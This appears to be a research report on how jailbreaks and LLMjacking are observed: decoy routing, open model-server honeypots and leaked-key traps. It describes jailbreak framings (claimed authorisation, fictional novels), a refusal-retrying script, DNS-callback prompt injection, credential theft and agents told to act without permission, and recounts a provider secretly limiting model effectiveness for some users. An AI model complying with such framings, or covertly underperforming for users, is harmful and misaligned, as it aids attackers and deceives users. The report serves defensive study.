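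Li and colleagues also conclude that *HoneyTrap* does not worsen answers to harmless users. They report average quality scores of 7.1 to 8.4 for the four models with the defence on, but no scores for the same models with it off. The agents bring the total delay to between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds per exchange. The team regards this delay as a useful burden on attackers, but customers would notice it too if the system ran on every request.

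### Security researchers sent to the decoy

People who defend computers often ask about attacks, so a detector easily mistakes them for attackers. HoneyRoute diverted 9 of 30 legitimate security questions, such as how to harden a firewall for web applications. Jin then trained an extra classifier on 37 other harmless security questions and 40 attacks. This classifier can veto a diversion when the original score is borderline, between 0.5 and 0.8. With the veto, HoneyRoute diverted only 1 of the 30 questions and still caught all the attacks in the test.

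This is the largest improvement Jin reports from the retraining loop, but the loop was a simulation in which Jin supplied the harmless questions and their labels. In a live service, someone would first have to identify the harmless questions among the diverted requests.

Sometimes the text of a request does not contain enough information to tell an attacker from a legitimate user. In describing the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists penetration testing and exploit development as normal security work that looks like an attack. Whether this work is legitimate depends on who is asking and with whose permission. Anthropic blocks it for now, along with many less risky requests, because it wants a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made the same choice for biology, knowing that this would send many legitimate users to a weaker model.

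A provider that fears one missed attack more than many false alarms will set its thresholds low. This policy is reasonable for preventing harm but poor for collecting data, because much of the decoy's traffic will come from defenders who were wrongly flagged. Researchers who reuse a safety classifier to select traffic should therefore set a separate, higher threshold for the study.

Commercial providers already reroute suspicious requests, though they usually disclose it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes sending high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber abilities. The page warns that rerouting may affect security professionals, and the request logs show which model answered. For OpenAI's newer cyber models, *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary suspensions instead of rerouting.

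In June 2026, Anthropic tried a hidden restriction on Fable 5. The model would "limit effectiveness" for users who asked for help developing frontier models, without notifying them, according to the system card quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, the company made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now lets users choose whether a blocked conversation switches to another model. A decoy study needs the secrecy that Anthropic gave up, and it also raises the question of whether deceiving paying users is acceptable.

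### How much of the decoy's log would be attacks

A real service receives far more harmless requests than attacks, so even a fairly accurate detector can fill a decoy with harmless ones. The effect can be estimated from Jin's larger test, in which HoneyRoute had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.82.

Jin gives a total of 1,103 samples but lists 600 attacks made from altered seed prompts, 496 prompts from a public jailbreak collection and 520 benign requests, which add up to 1,616. There were probably 600 attacks in all, because HoneyRoute missed 12 attacks, and 12 misses out of 600 match its recall of 0.98. That would leave 503 benign requests rather than 520.

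If HoneyRoute caught 588 attacks, a precision of 0.82 implies that it also wrongly diverted about 129 benign requests (588 × 0.18/0.82). That is 25 percent of the benign requests if there were 520, or 26 percent if there were 503. With 520 benign requests and 583 attacks, the share is 24 percent, so the inconsistency in the counts hardly affects the result.

Now suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1 percent are attacks. A detector with a recall of 0.98 diverts 980 of the 1,000 attacks. If it also diverts 24 percent of the 99,000 harmless requests, the decoy receives 23,760 of those, and attacks make up

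980 / (980 + 23,760) ≈ 4 percent

of its log. The table repeats the calculation with two other error rates. One is the 3.3 percent (1 in 30) that Jin measured on security questions after adding the veto. The other comes from Llama Guard 4, an open guard model that Jin ran on the same larger test, where it caught fewer attacks but had a precision of 0.967.

| Detector | Harmless requests diverted | Attacks in the log | Harmless requests in the log | Attack share |
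|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyRoute, larger test | 24% | 980 | 23,760 | 4% |
| HoneyRoute, rate for security questions with veto | 3.3% | 980 | 3,267 | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4, larger test | 3.7% | 922 | 3,663 | 20% |

Jin prefers HoneyRoute's balance of errors because missing an attack harms a provider more than diverting a harmless request. For a jailbreak study, Llama Guard 4 looks like the better choice. It would miss 58 more attacks out of 1,000, but it would also divert about 20,000 fewer harmless conversations to the researchers, many of them private.

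The 23 percent estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single error in 30 questions. A 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent, so the attack share could be anywhere from about 6 to 62 percent.

The 4 percent attack share of the log may be too low, because test sets tend to contain many harmless requests that resemble attacks. A detector that diverts 45 percent of these hard cases and 3 percent of other harmless requests would divert 24 percent of a test set with equal numbers of both. If hard cases make up only 5 percent of real harmless traffic, it would divert about 5 percent of that traffic, and the attack share of the log would rise to 16 percent. Fable 5 shows how much the mix matters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8 percent of tasks in a broad set of tests, while a different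 tester found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

A language model generated Jin's benign requests, and 43 of the false diversions were Chinese technical questions, which HoneyRoute scores too high. A service with few such questions should have fewer false diversions. But results from Jin's recorded customer traffic are mixed. In a stress test, HoneyRoute diverted 7 of 100 harmless customer requests. In another sample of 300, 22.3 percent scored above 0.7, mainly because long, instruction-like requests tend to score high. The false diversion rate of 24 percent might therefore be roughly right for that service.

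A second check before diversion would help. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defense for web applications that moves a visitor to an isolated copy only after a stronger sign of attack, such as using a planted credential or requesting a fake page. A model provider could use bait questions in a similar way. If the second check flagged 90 percent of the attacks in the first row of the table and 5 percent of the harmless requests, 882 attacks and 1,188 harmless requests would be diverted, raising the attack share from 4 to 43 percent. It is unknown whether bait questions are that accurate, because Wu and colleagues did not test them on harmless users.

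### Retraining on what the decoy catches

HoneyRoute is designed to label diverted conversations as attacks and train the next version of its classifiers on them. If 96 percent of those conversations are harmless and nobody reviews them, the classifiers will learn to repeat their own false alarms. Jin requires each new version to pass fixed accuracy tests before it goes live, which would catch a sudden decline. Accuracy on the test set stayed the same over three daily versions. Jin could not show that retraining helps the classifiers detect more attacks, because they already caught all 496 prompts from the public collection and 83 disguised attacks.

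*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that retraining can work, although it used no decoy. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. A detector retrained every week on its own past classifications missed 0.3 percent overall and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests. At those rates, about 91 percent of the log in the example above would be attacks. However, the jailbreaks and most of the harmless requests came from different sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart than requests to a single service.

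Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. It fails on a completely new kind of attack, so such an attack would not reach a decoy. Piet and colleagues therefore also check the production model's traffic. They separate a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attach it to several known harmful questions and see whether the model answers them. This method missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It is less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, but it found some new ones that the detector had missed.

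## What open decoy servers record, and how little of it is jailbreaking

An open decoy server has no customers asking harmless questions, but scanners still fill its log. Of eight deployments from late 2025 and 2026, some received hundreds of thousands of requests, yet very few of their visitors attempted a jailbreak.

Most of the decoys imitated Ollama. Several also imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to commercial model providers and stores the keys for those providers. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a fleet spread across several cloud providers and regions, which makes it easier to tell internet-wide scanning from targeted attacks. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents. HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón, imitates five interfaces at a single site. The HIVE-AI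 figures below come from a summary by Elzer and colleagues.

| Deployment | Period | Design | Recorded | Average per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama decoys, number not published | 91,403 sessions | Unknown |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | Decoys of Ollama, LiteLLM and two agent platforms | About 91,000 probes from more than 1,400 addresses | Unknown |
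| Raspberry Pi experiment described by Kaspersky | One month, published in April 2026 | One device with 500 saved replies | More than 113,000 requests | 3,800 |
| InferD (Hammouchi and Lenzini) | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | One server with 14 imitation services | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 430 |
| Ollure (Elzer and colleagues) | 84 days, 29 June to 20 September 2026 | Both versions of the decoy, each in a commercial cloud and on a university network | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 870 |
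| HIVE-AI | 20 days | One site with five imitation interfaces | 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses | 830 |
| Vectoral (Lenhard) | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 14 decoys of Ollama, LiteLLM and vLLM, another model server | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses | 1,090 |
| Wiz | 90 days | Decoys of many AI services | No totals published | Unknown |

The daily averages are closer together than the totals. The Raspberry Pi's average stands out only if all its requests are counted. About 870 a day, or 23 percent, were aimed at AI features.

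A few senders account for much of the traffic. Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions (88 percent), all within eleven days. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollure decoy, 22 percent of everything the four decoys recorded. In InferD's log, the five busiest networks sent 61 percent of the requests. Request counts therefore reflect how often a handful of scripts repeat themselves more than how many people are interested. Address counts are a better measure of the number of people, although one operator can use many addresses.

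### From discovery to free use

Shodan found the Raspberry Pi within three hours of its launch, and requests that looked like reconnaissance began an hour later. Only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses that contacted Ollure requested its root page, where a scanner would normally begin. Elzer and colleagues suggest that the other visitors may have got Ollure's address from Shodan or gone straight to known Ollama paths.

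The visitor then asks which models and software the server has. Such requests made up 79 percent of Ollure's traffic and 76.5 percent of Vectoral's, including simple health checks. Most visits probably end here. In InferD's log, 71 percent of addresses sent only one request.

Those who stay usually ask a trivial question to confirm that a real model answers. GreyNoise counted the ones its decoys received most often:

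| Prompt | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| The number of states in the United States | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| The number of r's in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

GreyNoise thinks the senders chose harmless questions to identify the model without setting off an alarm. The two busiest addresses sent such questions to more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family, and both had a history of exploiting software flaws. GreyNoise concludes that a professional group was compiling a list of targets, especially badly configured gateways that would give access to paid models. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in other decoy logs, but thinks the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. The two readings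 are compatible, since using a gateway's paid models without permission is theft.

Some of this testing is repetitive. Zenity Labs recorded one address that sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models while trying 40 different keys. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, asked a model what it was. On LiteLLM decoys that still had the default key, Wiz saw attackers ask for the model's name first. The name reveals which provider is behind the gateway, and attackers use that to decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up its quota or move on.

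A small number of visitors try to use the model. The Raspberry Pi was better equipped to respond to them than most decoys without a model, because its replies came from a real Qwen model and a script chose the most relevant one. It received 175 attempts to use the model in its last week. Kaspersky reports that the tasks visitors attempted included extracting information from a microprocessor's documentation, writing an erotic novel, sorting social media posts about new software vulnerabilities, and reaching Anthropic's models through the server.

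Other visitors sell the access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that the security firm Pillar Security recorded in 35,000 sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Three connected groups found open endpoints, checked that they worked and made money from them. Resale might also explain why 172 requests in Ollure's log instructed the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, two much more capable models. A reseller could use such instructions to pass off a small stolen model as an expensive one, but the requests don't show the senders' intent.

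### Riddles with changing numbers

A fixed question is a weak test of whether a server is a decoy. Once the owner has seen the question in the log, they can add the right answer to the reply pool, and the decoy will pass every time. If the script sending the question changes the numbers in it, the stored answer will be wrong, but the script can still compute the right answer to check the reply.

The most common test in Lenhard's data was a riddle of this type. A farmer has 30 sheep, all run away except 20 that stay in the barn, and the model has to say how many are left there. The numbers were different each time. A decoy that extracts the two numbers and subtracts them will also fail, because it will answer 10 instead of 20.

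Even this test has a weakness, because the answer is always the second number. A decoy designer who recognises the riddle can write a rule for it, and the scanner's author then has to find new wording. Another prompt in Lenhard's log is harder to cover with a rule. The model has to reverse a short code, add 3 to its digit and capitalise the letters. A weak model could easily get this wrong, so the test can separate good models from poor ones as well as real models from fake ones.

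Some frequent test questions need no reasoning. One client sent Vectoral's decoys 6,408 requests to multiply 17 by 19 and reply with a fixed phrase that already contained the answer, 323, so any decoy that could copy the phrase would pass. The phrase also included the word "router", so the client was probably checking that a connection still worked.

Scanner authors respond to decoys. In the third week of the Raspberry Pi experiment, a scanner running from seven cloud providers began sending simple abstract questions to tell a live model from canned replies. If a decoy fails such a test, its log will contain the question but not the prompt that might have followed.

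### Replacing the model and stealing keys

Some visitors tried to swap the model a server was running, which would change the responses later users received. Lenhard considers this the most novel attack on Vectoral's decoys. Many programs let a model issue tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a file. An attacker who controls the model can alter those calls to reach the computers of developers who rely on it.

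Ollure's log contains several versions of this idea. In 29 requests, visitors tried to create a model under the name of an existing official one. In another 27, they inserted a message whose writer claimed to have found a flaw in the system and asked for a Bitcoin donation. In five, they set up a persona named Drakonchik, meant to charm users and recruit students and researchers for an AI institute.

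Attempts to steal credentials were more common. In Vectoral's data, 7.5 percent of requests, from 1,362 addresses, were searches for passwords, keys and configuration files, four times the share that Lenhard classed as jailbreaks and prompt extraction. Gateways are especially attractive targets because a single gateway may hold keys for every provider a company uses. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the firm's decoys, almost 3,000 of which tried to make the LiteLLM gateway send its stored keys to a server the attackers controlled.

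Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a more elaborate tool in 601 requests from three addresses. LiteLLM has a function that tests a connection to an outside tool by starting whatever program the caller names. The requests named Python and supplied an encoded script, which would have worked in three steps:

1. It searched the server's running programs for about 80 kinds of valuable setting, and its files for text in the format of a known key.
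2. It used the server's own cloud identity to request further secrets from the cloud provider.
3. It returned everything it had found inside the description of a made-up tool, as part of an ordinary reply.

Because of the last step, a defender who watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft. Three days after the first version arrived, two other addresses sent a longer version that also covered Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

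Wiz's decoys, unlike InferD, let attackers run commands. Some attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because it was not stored in any file. Others installed cryptocurrency miners, and one hid a miner in a folder named after the settings folder of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

Wiz also reports a form of prompt injection in which the attacker doesn't need to see the model's reply. The injected text tells an agent to run a command that looks up an internet address belonging to the attacker. If the attacker receives the lookup, they know the agent ran the command. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts that led to them, so the prompt it published is a reconstruction. To study the wording of such attacks, researchers have to log the text that reaches the model as well as what happens on the machine.

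### Visitors who bring their own agents

An exposed server can also supply the model for somebody else's AI agent. The operator enters the server's address in the agent's settings, sends a greeting to check that it responds, and then sends the agent's full instructions. Zenity Labs caught three operators doing this in the spring of 2026:

- One sent a prompt of 140,000 characters with the instructions for Strix, a program that searches for security weaknesses on its own. It told the agent to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. This was the operator who targeted the French auction site.
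- Another sent the definitions of 150 attack tools from a package called HexStrike AI but named no target, so they were probably still setting it up.
- The third connected OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and replaced its standing instructions with a persona for analysing how websites work.

Money is one motive for using these servers. Zenity describes a group that was running five sub-agents and had used up its paid credits with a model provider. The group's error messages showed that it had listed the decoy as a fallback for when its normal provider was unavailable. Sekoia's decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents, drew a different kind of visitor, who stole the server's credentials and then tried to turn the existing agent into an assistant for attacks.

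The two academic decoys recorded much less of this. Ollure received some requests that offered the model tools, such as one for reading files, but Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoy to attack a third party. InferD recorded no agent sessions of more than one step, which Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute partly to its canned replies.

### The share of jailbreaks

Lenhard puts jailbreaks and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions in one category, which made up 1.8 percent of requests, or about 7,700 of 426,832. These came from only 32 of the 11,312 addresses that contacted the decoys (0.3 percent), an average of about 240 requests per address.

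With so few senders, the 1.8 percent figure could depend heavily on one of them. Suppose that one of the 32 was as persistent as the client that sent the same multiplication 6,408 times. Without that sender, the share would fall to

(7,683 − 6,408) / (426,832 − 6,408) ≈ 0.3 percent

Lenhard does not publish counts for each address, so there is no way to check whether this happened.

In Ollure's data, jailbreaks are rarer still. Elzer and colleagues sorted 55,819 prompts by topic and labelled 19 of them (about 1 in 2,900) toxic, meaning they asked for plainly harmful content such as a drug recipe. Only 9 of the 19 were distinct, and four of the 19 were copies of a single prompt.

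| Measure | Vectoral | Ollure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests | 1.8% | 0.007% |
| Share of requests that carried a prompt | About 24% | 0.03% |
| Share of all addresses | 0.3% | Not published |
| Distinct prompts | Not published | 9 |

Jailbreaks and extraction attempts made up a surprisingly high 24 percent of the prompts in Vectoral's traffic. They were 1.8 percent of all requests, and another 5.8 percent tested or used a model, so prompts of all kinds came to 7.6 percent. The share of senders was much lower: of the roughly 660 addresses that sent prompts, 32, or about 5 percent, sent jailbreaks or extraction attempts. The 5 percent is more useful for estimating how many visitors try to get past a model's safeguards.

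Different definitions explain part of the gap between the two studies. Lenhard counted prompts by their intended effect on the model, while Elzer and colleagues counted them by the content requested. In one prompt that Lenhard quotes, the sender declares every safety layer disabled and then requests only a harmless fixed phrase, presumably to test whether the model will comply. That prompt would probably not have counted as toxic in the Danish study. Ollure's share would rise to 7.7 percent if it included all questions about the model, its host and earlier messages, but many of those are only about which model is answering.

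Both counts may also miss jailbreaks inside an agent's standing instructions. The instructions for Strix and for the hacking tool that Clark observed on an open server both claim full authorisation for the test. Clark interprets the claim as a way to keep the model cooperative. It counts as a jailbreak if the model would have refused without it, but nobody tested that.

These rates make it hard to build a collection of jailbreaks from open servers. Ollure's four decoys ran for 336 decoy-days and captured 9 distinct harmful prompts, or one per decoy every 37 days. At that rate, ten decoys would take just over a year to collect 100. It would probably take longer, because repeats become more likely as the collection grows.

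### Asking for a model that does not refuse

Visitors to Ollure requested abliterated models far more often than they asked for harmful content. They made 501 attempts to download one, or 26 for every toxic prompt. Many of the other download requests named non-existent models, apparently to test permissions. A third of the 1,512 requests for a recognisable model were for an abliterated one. All of Ollure's download requests came from 45 addresses, so this preference belongs to a small group. The hacking tool that Clark observed also requested an abliterated version of Llama 3.3 in its first probes.

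The likely reason for the lack of jailbreaks is that visitors to an open server can install an unrestricted model instead. The download requests suggest this, but none of the studies tested it. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi didn't even need to install one, because its owner advertised a model without safety training.

Some of the evidence fits it poorly. Visitors called an abliterated model 165 times through Ollure's main text-generation path, but that path received only 4 toxic prompts, so at least 161 of the calls contained something else, perhaps another test question. Some scanners may work through a list of popular model names that includes abliterated ones. Vectoral's decoys also received a campaign that tried to create a new model with a saved persona that never refuses. At least one visitor who could manage the server's models therefore still relied on a prompt.

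Decoys may also record few jailbreaks because visitors give up on a server that fails their test questions before they send anything revealing, or because they want free computing power for tasks that no model would refuse. The people who scan for servers may also be different from the people who use them, in which case the users would arrive only after buying the address.

A researcher could test the main explanation, that visitors skip jailbreaks because they can change the model, with two decoys running the same live model. One would appear to install whatever a visitor requests, and the other would reject every download. If the explanation is right, the second should receive more jailbreaks. Vectoral's results are weak evidence for this, because its fleet included imitations of LiteLLM, which normally connects callers to commercial models they cannot alter, and it recorded a much higher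 share of jailbreaks than Ollure. However, Lenhard does not report which of the three imitated products received the jailbreaks.

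## Leaked-key traps and the resale service one of them exposed

A leaked key should attract more jailbreaks than an open server, because the thief cannot replace the commercial model behind the key with one that never refuses. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* scores five ways attackers reach models, and for the models' willingness to answer offensive requests, it gives stolen keys 1 out of 5 and open servers 5.

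The clearest public account of real jailbreaks captured against real models is still Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, published in October 2024.

### A key left on GitHub

In the first half of 2024, Permiso investigated several thefts of access to Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service through which customers use models from Anthropic and other developers. The thieves had nearly always found a key exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It was unclear what they wanted the models for, because none of the victims had turned on invocation logging, the setting that records prompts and replies. Bedrock leaves it off by default (Krebs on Security, 2024).

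Permiso therefore set up a decoy account with invocation logging on and leaked the key itself.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso puts the key in a file on GitHub. Strangers try to use it within minutes. Amazon warns Permiso that the key is public. |
| 25 June to 6 August | Visitors from 12 networks keep trying Bedrock, using nine of its functions. |
| 1 August | Amazon finds the key again, sends a second warning and places the key under a quarantine that does not cover Bedrock. |
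| 5 August | One visitor's calls to the models rise sharply. |
| 6 August | Amazon sends a third notice and blocks further use of Bedrock. |
| 15 August | Permiso reports the case to Anthropic and Amazon. Both later receive the full logs from 5 August onwards. |
| 3 September | Anthropic confirms that it knows of the jailbreak techniques and is working on fixes. |
| 9 September | Amazon confirms that the case does not involve a vulnerability in Bedrock. |
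| 2 October | Amazon extends the quarantine to Bedrock model calls. |

For almost six weeks, the trap recorded little more than access checks. Attackers whom Permiso has observed start by checking whether the account can use a particular model. If it can't, they request access by submitting a form with a company name, a website and a reason, or they reuse the form the account's owner already submitted. They send prompts only after that.

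The heavy use began on day 41. Over two days, the models answered more than 75,000 calls, almost all from a single address in Moldova. Amazon stopped the calls about 35 hours after they had reached the thousands, and later criticised the researchers for not acting on its warnings. Krebs on Security put the bill at $3,500, or less than 5 cents a call. Sustaining that traffic would cost more than $50,000 a month, which explains why people use stolen keys.

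Krebs on Security also wrote that a sex-chat service was using the key within minutes, but in Permiso's timeline only the first attempts came that early. This matters for planning similar studies, because a trap that closed after a month would have recorded the checks but missed nearly all of the jailbreaks.

### What the prompts contained

The prompts came from a role-play service, where customers chat with invented characters. Permiso found that almost all of the role-play was sexual and that a small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children. To get the models to comply, the service used jailbreak templates, which are blocks of text that people reuse across conversations. Ian Ahl, who wrote the study, told Krebs on Security that a typical template describes a writer researching a book in which everyone is a consenting adult. The conversation that follows often includes non-consensual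 acts anyway.

The operator probably supplied the templates, so the service's customers needed no skill at jailbreaking. They may not have known that the service ran on stolen access.

A call counts as successful if the model returns any text, including a refusal, so the figure of 75,000 successful calls does not measure how many jailbreaks worked. It also does not measure the number of separate attempts, because a chat program usually resends the whole conversation, including the template, with every message. If customers sent an average of 25 messages per conversation, 75,000 calls would amount to 3,000 conversations. Nearly all the calls came through one service, which may have used only a few templates. The log therefore records in detail how one operator jailbroke models in August 2024, but it is a very small sample of operators.

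### Why the attribution stayed circumstantial

The address in Moldova hosted no public service, so Permiso could learn nothing more from it. The team then searched for the jailbreaks and found online communities that share templates, instructions for building chatbots, and servers that offer access to commercial models. Almost every character name the team looked up appeared on Chub AI, a site where users create and share characters.

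Permiso calls this link circumstantial. The templates were public and the characters were popular, and Ahl admitted in SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* that the match was "hard to count as hard evidence". Chub denied any connection and told SC Media that it runs its own models on its own infrastructure, and that its characters appear in prompts because it is the largest open repository of them.

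Chub's explanation is plausible. If many role-play services borrow from the same public collection, their prompts will all match it, and a match is weak evidence of which service had the key. A match to a character or template that had never been public would have been much stronger evidence. The same problem affects any attempt to identify an attacker from the wording of a jailbreak, because people copy wording that works.

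### Sysdig's prompts from the same summer

Two weeks before Permiso published, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described a similar mix of prompts. Sysdig detected more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July. About 95 percent of the prompts were role-play, most of it adult.

Sysdig reports that the prompts were mainly in English (80 percent) and Korean (10 percent), but these shares may not describe the role-play. The team first filtered the data to about 4,800 prompts, close to 5 percent of 85,000, so the filter probably removed the role-play and kept the rest.

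Some of the other uses were ordinary. A student at a Russian university, where sanctions limited legal access, was working on a degree project about a chatbot, and someone else wanted help with a puzzle in a picture.

One jailbreak that Sysdig published presents the session as an authorised security test and its content as part of a novel. Sysdig also found a script that an attacker had asked a model to write. The script searches each reply for common refusal phrases, such as an apology. If it finds one, it abandons the reply and automatically sends the same prompt again, because a model's answers vary and a later one may comply.

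Because of scripts like this, the most frequent jailbreak in a log could be one of the least reliable. If a script resends a prompt until it works, a prompt that works every time will appear in the log once, while one that works a fifth of the time will appear five times on average.

The two studies support each other less than their similar results suggest, because both covered the same cloud service in the same summer and each received most of its requests in a short burst. The models they mention most, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date. The findings are good evidence that people used stolen access for role-play in 2024, but not that 95 percent of jailbreaks today are for role-play.

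### Thieves who check for logging

People often use stolen keys through a reverse proxy, a server that holds the keys and forwards their requests. Sysdig explains that the popular role-play program SillyTavern lets users enter the address of such a server, so they never see the key their chats are billed to.

Permiso found that oai-reverse-proxy, the most popular reverse proxy for this purpose, checks whether a key's account has invocation logging on. By default, it doesn't use keys from accounts that do. "Enabling logging is actually a deterrent to these attackers," Ahl told Krebs on Security.

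Permiso's decoy account had logging on, and visitors called nine functions, one of which reads the logging setting. Some visitors may have seen that logging was on and left. The operator who sent the 75,000 calls must have missed the logging or not cared about it, and was probably not running oai-reverse-proxy with its default settings.

Other thieves switch prompt logging off. When they did this in accounts that Sysdig watched, Amazon's general activity log still recorded which model they called, but not the text of their prompts. Sysdig therefore learned what attackers did with the models only from those who had not checked whether prompt logging was on.

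Both studies therefore caught the less careful users of stolen access. More careful users may have had more to hide or better jailbreaks, but a trap with visible logging is unlikely to reveal either.

A researcher can deny the bait key permission to turn logging off, but a thief may still be able to see that it is on. A more discreet option is a bait key for the researcher's own proxy, which would save each request before forwarding it to a real model. The thief would then have no logging setting to inspect. However, the researcher would have to leak the proxy's address along with the key, and a cautious thief might wonder who runs it.

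### Bait keys after 2024

Amazon's October 2024 change makes the experiment hard to repeat in the same way. Once Amazon quarantines a leaked key, the thief can no longer use it to call Bedrock's models, although it may still work for other things. In *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, Constantin (2026) reported that 88 percent of the leaked credentials researchers tested still authenticated.

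Keys for other model services may not last that long. Fishbein found 647 such keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that scans for malware, and about 99.5 percent no longer worked. Many of the files were old, but Fishbein suspects that model providers search the site for their own keys and cancel them. Anyone who wants a planted key to work for weeks may therefore need the provider's cooperation.

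Later experiments have mostly measured how quickly attackers act. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes exposing working keys that gave access to a few Amazon services, including model endpoints. The first calls came 9 to 17 minutes after exposure, according to Cyber Security News. Attackers first checked the account's spending, which shows whether the account is worth stealing and attracts less attention than the usual identity check. They then listed the available models and tried to call them.

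A campaign in August and September 2026 was faster. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr, describes decoy web servers whose configuration files contained bait credentials for Amazon's cloud. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and, ten seconds later, made 19 calls to the cheapest text-generating model Amazon sells.

The script that stole the keys connected from six addresses in six days and posed as AI companies' web crawlers. It also looked for the files where coding assistants and chat programs store their keys. It collected 52 sets of credentials, but hrbrmstr had attached a policy that denied them every action. This design costs little to run and gives the thief nothing, but it can record only the theft and the first test, because a thief has no reason to send a jailbreak when no model answers.

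AI agents now carry out such thefts too. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes an agent that reached an Amazon decoy offering several fake tools. The agent read the tools' descriptions and, 348 milliseconds later, picked the one that returned cloud credentials. It had tested the credentials within ten seconds.

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University ran the largest of these experiments. They hid keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 software packages, which they published on eight public registries over four months. Markovic (2026) reported in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* that the fastest thief used an Amazon key 7.86 seconds after publication. In the first round of 100 packages, the median time was 51 seconds.

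The model keys followed a slower pattern, which the researchers call validate-wait-exploit. Someone tested the OpenAI keys soon after each release and then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last release, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours. They used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had tested the keys, sold them and left them idle until a buyer needed them. Permiso's key also had a long quiet period before its two busy days, so thieves may have sold it too.

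Those 143 requests averaged about 126,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. An agent with a long history or a program that processes large documents seems more likely to have sent them than a person typing questions. Token counts are not enough to tell whether any of the requests was a jailbreak.

Markovic notes that in the second round, nobody spent any tokens with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions. Thieves used the unrestricted keys despite the small balances. To attract people who use stolen models, a researcher should therefore limit the money in the account rather than the key's permissions.

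### The market for stolen access

Permiso had found one customer-facing service, and investigators have since described a wider trade. Unit 42, the research team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports on "transfer stations", grey-market vendors that sell model use at a fraction of the retail price. High prices and regional restrictions create the demand. Microsoft took one criminal group, Storm-2139, to court in January 2025, according to Kuboid Secure Layer's *LLMjacking*.

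Pillar Security's decoy servers helped expose another seller. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) linked activity on those servers to a commercial marketplace. Fishbein describes the marketplace's product as a subscription to a single gateway with stolen Ollama servers behind it.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of the trade in keys. As Heaton (2026) explains in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, Google distinguishes the criminals who steal access from "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to them. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models. In one incident, an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight hours, about 30 times the hourly rate on Permiso's account. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company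 AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports an even faster case from the security firm CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

The uses investigators described in 2026 involved hacking more than role-play. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. In October and early November, Amazon's decoys received requests from criminals' agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing. The requests included the agents' notes on their campaigns. Heaton writes that in the largest campaign, the agents used stolen keys to run their models while searching for more keys.

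None of this shows that role-play has declined, since security firms have more reason to investigate hacking. But a new bait key might attract a different mix of prompts from the one Permiso saw. It might also need replacing more often, because the ARTEX agents rated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, whereas Permiso's key got the most use after 41 days.

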